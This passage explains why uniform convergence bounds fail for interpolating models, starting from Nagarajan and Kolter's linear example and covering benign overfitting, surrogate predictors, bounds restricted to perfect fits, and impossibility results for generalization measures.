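With batches of 32, the bounds moved in the same direction as the test error, but only about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. With 16,384 training examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

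Much of the growth in the norms seems to come from changes to the weights that hardly affect predictions. As the training sets grew, the weights learned from two independent samples ended up farther apart, even when training started from the same point. Yet every network on the straight line between the two sets of weights had the same test error.

### A linear example

Nagarajan and Kolter then built a problem in which they could prove what goes wrong. Each input has a signal part x₁ and a noise part x₂, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m, so its squared length is about 32.

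The learner is a linear predictor that starts from zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the sum of y⟨w, x⟩ over the training examples. The learned weights are

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σ y_i x₂,ᵢ.

The signal part adds 2mu · 2u = 4m‖u‖² = 4 to the margin of every example. The noise part adds about 32 to the margin of a training example, because w₂ contains that example's own noise vector. It adds almost nothing to the margin of a new example, whose noise vector is almost orthogonal to those of all the training examples.

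If we reverse the noise part of every training example but keep its signal part and label, the noise subtracts 32 instead of adding it.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training, with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The predictor is very accurate on new data. If D is 1,000 times m, the noise contribution on a new example has a standard deviation of about 1, and the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. But it gets every example in the altered dataset wrong. A Gaussian vector and its negative are equally likely, so the altered dataset has exactly the same distribution as the original.

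### Why uniform convergence fails here

The theorem concerns the tightest possible uniform convergence bound. Given a set of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, the class contains only the predictors that the algorithm returns on those samples. The bound is the largest value of |L(f) − L̂(f)| over all predictors in this class and all samples in the set. A smaller class would leave out predictors that training produces.

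Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4, if D is large enough, the generalization gap is at most ε but this bound is at least 1 − ε. D has to exceed m by a factor that grows with ln(m/δ) and ln(1/ε).

Let S be a random sample and S′ its altered version. S falls outside the chosen set with probability at most δ, and so does S′, because the two have the same distribution. With δ = 1/4, both are in the set at least half the time. In nearly all of those cases, the predictor trained on S has a true risk near 0 but an error of 100% on S′. Since that predictor belongs to the class and S′ belongs to the set, the bound must be at least as large as the difference between these two error rates, which is nearly 1.

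A uniform convergence bound may exclude a share δ of the samples, but it has to exclude the same samples for every predictor. Here each predictor has its own bad sample, and excluding all of those would exclude most samples.

This is a serious problem for complexity measures. Any restricted class F_{μ,α} that covers the typical results of training contains this smallest class, so a better μ can't help. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to bounds with a different value for each predictor, and to PAC-Bayes bounds. The ordinary norm bound fails too. The weight vector has length 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is 36, so the capacity term is 2 × 6√m × 5.7 / (36√m), or about 1.9, for every sample size.

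Setting w₂ to zero would leave a classifier with very few weights, a low error and a good bound. The theorem implies that nobody can extend that bound to the original classifier by uniform convergence.

They found the same behaviour in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, which again leaves the distribution of the dataset unchanged. The network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training examples.

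### How far the theorem reaches

The linear example is a special case because u has length 1/√m, so the signal weakens as the training set grows and each sample size has its own distribution. If u kept a fixed length, the signal's contribution to the margin would grow with m until it exceeded 32, and the predictor would then classify the altered examples correctly. The same happens in the earlier example with one shared direction. One gradient step on its 10,000 examples gives the shared direction a contribution of 100 and an example's own serial number a contribution of about 1, so reversing the serial numbers changes no prediction.

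Nagarajan and Kolter also trained without explicit regularization, and they say that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay, for example.

The theorem's most important restriction is that it concerns two-sided bounds. These bounds fail because a predictor with low true risk has high error on some sample. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that a guarantee of good performance needs only the opposite direction, which is that bad predictors are unlikely to do well on the training data. In the linear example, every predictor in the smallest class has a true risk of at most ε, so L(f) − L̂(f) is at most ε on every sample.

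That one-sided bound is true but circular, because stating it requires already knowing that the predictors are good. The theorem also applies to the usual proofs. The Rademacher bound limits L − L̂ and L̂ − L by the same number, so if L̂ − L can be close to 1, that number must be close to 1 too. Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools purely one-sided.

The theorem might also not apply to data-dependent classes, such as the training paths that Leroux and colleagues survey, because it combines the results of training on many samples. But the bounds for these classes include a penalty for dependence on the data. The PAC-Bayes bounds that fail in the linear example have a similar term, so the penalty could be just as large.

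Some researchers have turned to algorithmic stability. The expected gap equals the average rise in the loss on a training example when a fresh example replaces it before training. In the linear example, the replacement lowers the margin on the old example from about 36 to about 4. Both are well above 1, so the ramp loss hardly changes, and stability explains the small gap that uniform convergence can't. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) cites the theorem as a reason to use stability. It argues that gradient descent is stable when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, because no single example then has much influence.

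*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that most applications of stability measure changes in the weights instead of changes in the predictions, and that the resulting bounds can be vacuous for models that fit their data perfectly. In the linear example, replacing one training example moves the weight vector by about 8 but barely changes predictions on new inputs.

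### The argument from noisy labels

Another objection applies to every bound on the gap. Suppose random errors flip a share q of all labels, in both the training data and new data. Even a predictor that always gives the correct label disagrees with a share q of the recorded labels, so no predictor has a true risk below q. A model that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error, so its gap is at least q, however many training examples there are.

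Bounds on the gap are not necessarily vacuous for models that fit noisy data perfectly, although Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that they are. If q = 10% and the two labels are equally common, guessing has an error rate of 50%. A bound that limits the gap of a perfect fit to 12% would prove that the true risk is at most 12%, which is within 2 percentage points of q, the best possible risk. A bound that tends to q as m grows would prove that the predictor becomes optimal.

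The argument does exclude the classical guarantee, in which the gap shrinks to zero for every predictor in the class. It also means that constant factors matter far more than usual. If the gap shrinks as 1/√m, a bound five times too large is still useful, since 25 times as much data makes up for the factor. But if the gap tends to 10%, a bound five times too large tends to 50% no matter how much data is added.

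*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) looks for a bound that tends to exactly the right limit. It quotes Mikhail Belkin, who said in a 2019 talk that no such bounds existed and that there was "no reason they should exist". An older result had the right form for the paper's problem, but its proven constant was 200,000 times the cube of log m.

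### How overfitting can be benign

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and its true risk still approaches the lowest possible value. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already suggests poor generalization. The best-understood case is linear regression with the squared loss, where the noise variance σ² replaces q.

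Zhou and colleagues study inputs with a few signal coordinates, which determine the label apart from noise, and a huge number of junk coordinates, which are unrelated to the label. Each junk coordinate has a tiny variance, and these variances add up to λ. They analyze the minimum-norm solution among those that fit the training data perfectly, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

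Suppose m = 10,000, λ = 100 and σ² = 1. The junk part of each training input has squared length about 100 and is almost orthogonal to the junk parts of the others, like the serial numbers in the earlier example. To fit a noise term ξ in one label, the learner can add ξ/100 times that input's junk part to the weights. This adds ξ²/100 to the squared norm of the weights, or about 100 over the training set. The junk part of a new input is almost orthogonal to all of these additions, so they barely affect its prediction.

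The junk coordinates also shrink the signal weights slightly, as an explicit penalty of λ‖w‖² would. With λ = 100 and m = 10,000 examples, the signal weights shrink by about 1%. Zhou and colleagues prove that the risk tends to σ² if λ grows more slowly than m and the number of junk coordinates goes to infinity for each m.

The large number of coordinates is essential. Even if the learner knew the data distribution and picked the perfect fit with the lowest true risk, its expected risk with p coordinates would be

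σ² (p − 1)/(p − 1 − m).

The risk is about 2σ² with twice as many coordinates as examples, and it falls to 1.1σ² only with about 11 times as many.

Ordinary uniform convergence fails in this problem. The smallest ball of weight vectors that contains the minimum-norm fit also contains predictors whose gap grows without limit, at least in proportion to √(m/λ). Most of these predictors' norm lies in a direction where the sample estimates the inputs' variance poorly.

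Choosing a more refined class doesn't help, because one can again reverse part of the data. In the simplest case there is no signal, so the labels are pure noise. If we reverse the signs of the junk coordinates and train on the result, the learned weights predict −y instead of y on the original sample. Their squared error on that sample is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while their true risk is σ². A two-sided bound must therefore be at least 3σ², but it would have to tend to σ² to be tight. Zhou and colleagues extend this argument to other algorithms that fit the data perfectly, including the one that minimizes the ℓ1 norm.

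### A nearby predictor that fits less well

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, answer these failures by applying uniform convergence to a different predictor. Let f be a perfect fit and g a surrogate, a predictor close to f that exists only in the proof. Since L̂(f) = 0,

L(f) = [L(f) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + L̂(g).

The middle term is the gap of g, and only this term needs uniform convergence.

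For linear regression, they take g to be the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its error on the real training labels is then just the average squared noise, about σ². Its gap tends to zero uniformly, under conditions on the inputs that earlier work on benign overfitting had introduced. The same earlier work shows that L(f) − L(g), the harm done by fitting the noise, also tends to zero. The sum tends to σ², as it should. (The first version of the paper claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, but a reader found an error and the authors corrected it.)

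They also study a classification problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of 2d random bits, and the learner misclassifies only the strings obtained by flipping every bit of a training input. With m training inputs, its risk is at most m/2^(2d), which is practically zero. But the learner is almost certain to get every input wrong on a dataset made up of these flipped strings, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

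The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and fills them in at random for each prediction. It is wrong on a flipped training input only if the random bits match, which happens with probability about 2^−k. For 100-bit strings, 10,000 examples and k = 30, the bound on the original learner's expected gap is about 0.013%.

The method depends on finding a good surrogate. Negrea and colleagues point out that a surrogate that ignores the sample has no gap, but the equation then becomes a tautology. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds that the analysis of linear regression doesn't identify a low norm as the reason for the low risk, and doesn't predict what happens with other perfect fits whose norm is slightly larger.

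### Counting only the perfect fits

Zhou and colleagues keep the original predictor and the norm ball but consider only the predictors in the ball that fit the training data perfectly. The quantity to bound is then the largest L(w) over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B and L̂(w) = 0.

This differs from the invalid measure that was 0 for every predictor that fits the sample, because the ball is fixed in advance. The claim is that, with high probability, no member of a fixed class both fits the sample perfectly and has a high risk. Learning theory has used claims of this kind for data without noise since the 1980s, and the tighter description-length bound for predictors with no training errors is one of them.

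They proved that if B is α times the norm of the minimum-norm fit, the largest risk among the perfect fits in the ball tends to exactly α²σ². A perfect fit whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. This refutes the strong form of the noise argument for this problem, because when α = 1 it gives a uniform convergence bound for perfect fits to noisy data that tends to the noise level. The bound needs both the norm limit and the perfect fit, since the ball also contains bad predictors that don't fit the data, and some perfect fits outside it are bad too.

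Koehler and colleagues extended the result from junk coordinates to Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix Σ. With high probability, every perfect fit with ‖w‖ ≤ B satisfies

L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) B² Tr(Σ) / m,

where Tr(Σ) is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of 1/m. B also has to be at least as large as the norm of the true weights w*. For inputs of length 1, B² was the earlier capacity of linear predictors with norm B, so the bound is essentially capacity divided by the number of examples. In the junk example, B² and Tr(Σ) are both about 100, which gives 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1, the noise variance.

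The general theorem covers any compact class, not just a ball. It uses the Gaussian width W, which is the average over random inputs x of the largest score |⟨w, x⟩| in the class. The main term of the bound is W²/m, and for a ball W is at most B√Tr(Σ). The proof uses a comparison theorem for Gaussian variables to replace the whole random matrix of training inputs with two random vectors. A predictor can then fit all m noisy labels only if m·L(w) is at most ⟨w, x⟩² for one random x, apart from small corrections and a term for w*.

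To turn this into a guarantee for the minimum-norm fit, one needs to know how large its norm is. Koehler and colleagues split the directions of the input space into a small set with high variance and a large set with low variance, whose covariance matrix is Σ₂. The norm is then at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(m/Tr(Σ₂)), and the risk is at most about

(σ + ‖w*‖ √(Tr(Σ₂)/m))².

This tends to σ² if the number of high-variance directions and ‖w*‖² Tr(Σ₂) are both small compared with m, and Tr(Σ₂)²/Tr(Σ₂²) is large compared with m. This last ratio equals the number of low-variance directions when they all have equal variance. When it is large, the noise that the model fits is spread over many low-variance directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new data.

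The same approach gave the first proof that the perfect fit with the smallest absolute-value norm can reach the lowest possible risk on noisy Gaussian data. But the proof requires the number of coordinates to grow faster than exponentially with m.

These results are about limits, and their corrections contain a constant that the proof shows only to be at most 66. With that value, the general theorem needs about 13,000 examples to apply at 95% confidence. The proofs also require Gaussian inputs and a linear model. Koehler and colleagues expect the bound to hold for other kinds of input, but say that applying the method to deep networks remains a challenge.

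### What a bound needs to know

Bartlett and Long proved a result that seems to conflict with this. The result covers any bound on excess risk (true risk minus the lowest possible risk) that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and δ, no matter how it is proved. The bound must hold for all distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian of a certain size, and it must not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two.

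For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the minimum-norm fit has excess risk at most a constant times 1/√m with high probability. But for most sample sizes, the bound is still above a fixed positive constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two sources of data. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian and never repeat, and overfitting is benign. In the second, the inputs come from a finite list not much longer than the training set, and each draw gets a fresh noisy label. When an input repeats, the minimum-norm fit depends only on the average of its labels. Merging the repeats gives a sample that looks exactly like a somewhat smaller sample from a source without repeats, so the learned predictors look the same too. But with the finite list, many future inputs appeared exactly once in training, and for each of these the predictor returns the single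 noisy label from training, so its excess risk is at least a constant. The bound must be at least this large to hold for the finite list, which makes it far too large for the benign source.

Koehler and colleagues reply that their bound uses the training error, which this proof leaves out. Repeated inputs with conflicting labels make a perfect fit impossible, so a training error of zero rules out samples with such repeats. Their bound also assumes Gaussian inputs, which excludes inputs drawn from the finite list. The two theorems are therefore compatible.

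Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, allow the bound to use the whole training set, and their result doesn't require noisy labels. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution. For a class of VC dimension d and a sample of at most d/2 examples, they prove that no bound computed from the sample and the learned predictor can be uniformly tight. Any such estimate of the true risk is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers.

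A simple case shows where the 1/8 can come from. The class shatters d equally likely inputs, the true labels are random, and there are d/2 training examples, so at least half of the inputs are missing from the sample. One learner happens to favour the true labeling and returns it, so its risk is 0. Another guesses the missing labels and gets about half of them wrong, so its risk is at least about 1/4. Both return a random labeling that fits the sample, so an estimate based only on the predictor and the sample can't distinguish the two learners. Any such estimate is off by at least 1/8 for one of them.

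Knowing which algorithm produced the predictor might help. For example, if an algorithm always returns the same predictor, its training error is a good estimate of its risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that for rich enough classes there is a trade-off between learning well and being able to tell that one has. Their main example is parity functions, each of which computes whether a certain subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two of these functions disagree on half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm learns some parities from so few examples that others fit the same sample. Its risk is 0 if the true function is the parity it returns and 1/2 if it is one of the others, so an estimate of the risk can be off by 1/4. With 11 labels, the corresponding functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, and the possible error in the estimate rises to about 0.45.

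*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) discusses a related result for bounds based on how much information the learned weights contain about the sample. For one convex learning problem, every algorithm that generalizes has some distribution on which the existing bounds of this kind are loose. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) treats the question as part of a wider one about when a sample can be used to estimate the probability of an event that depends on that sample. Its definition of when this is possible nearly coincides with the algorithm-dependent definition of Gastpar and colleagues when the event is a mistake by the learned classifier.

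How much the impossibility of uniform tightness matters for complexity measures is debatable. Gastpar and colleagues think their first theorem covers norm, margin and sharpness bounds for large networks, but acknowledge that others disagree. A bound can also be useful without being tight everywhere, as the norm bound was in the shared-direction example. The theorem shows that some looseness is unavoidable, so a low bound on real networks depends on favourable data and a favourable algorithm.

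Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, because their theorems don't rule out tight bounds there. The bound for low-norm perfect fits is an example, since it assumes Gaussian data and is tight for the minimum-norm fit when overfitting is benign. Nobody has yet stated assumptions that give a tight bound for a deep network trained on photographs.
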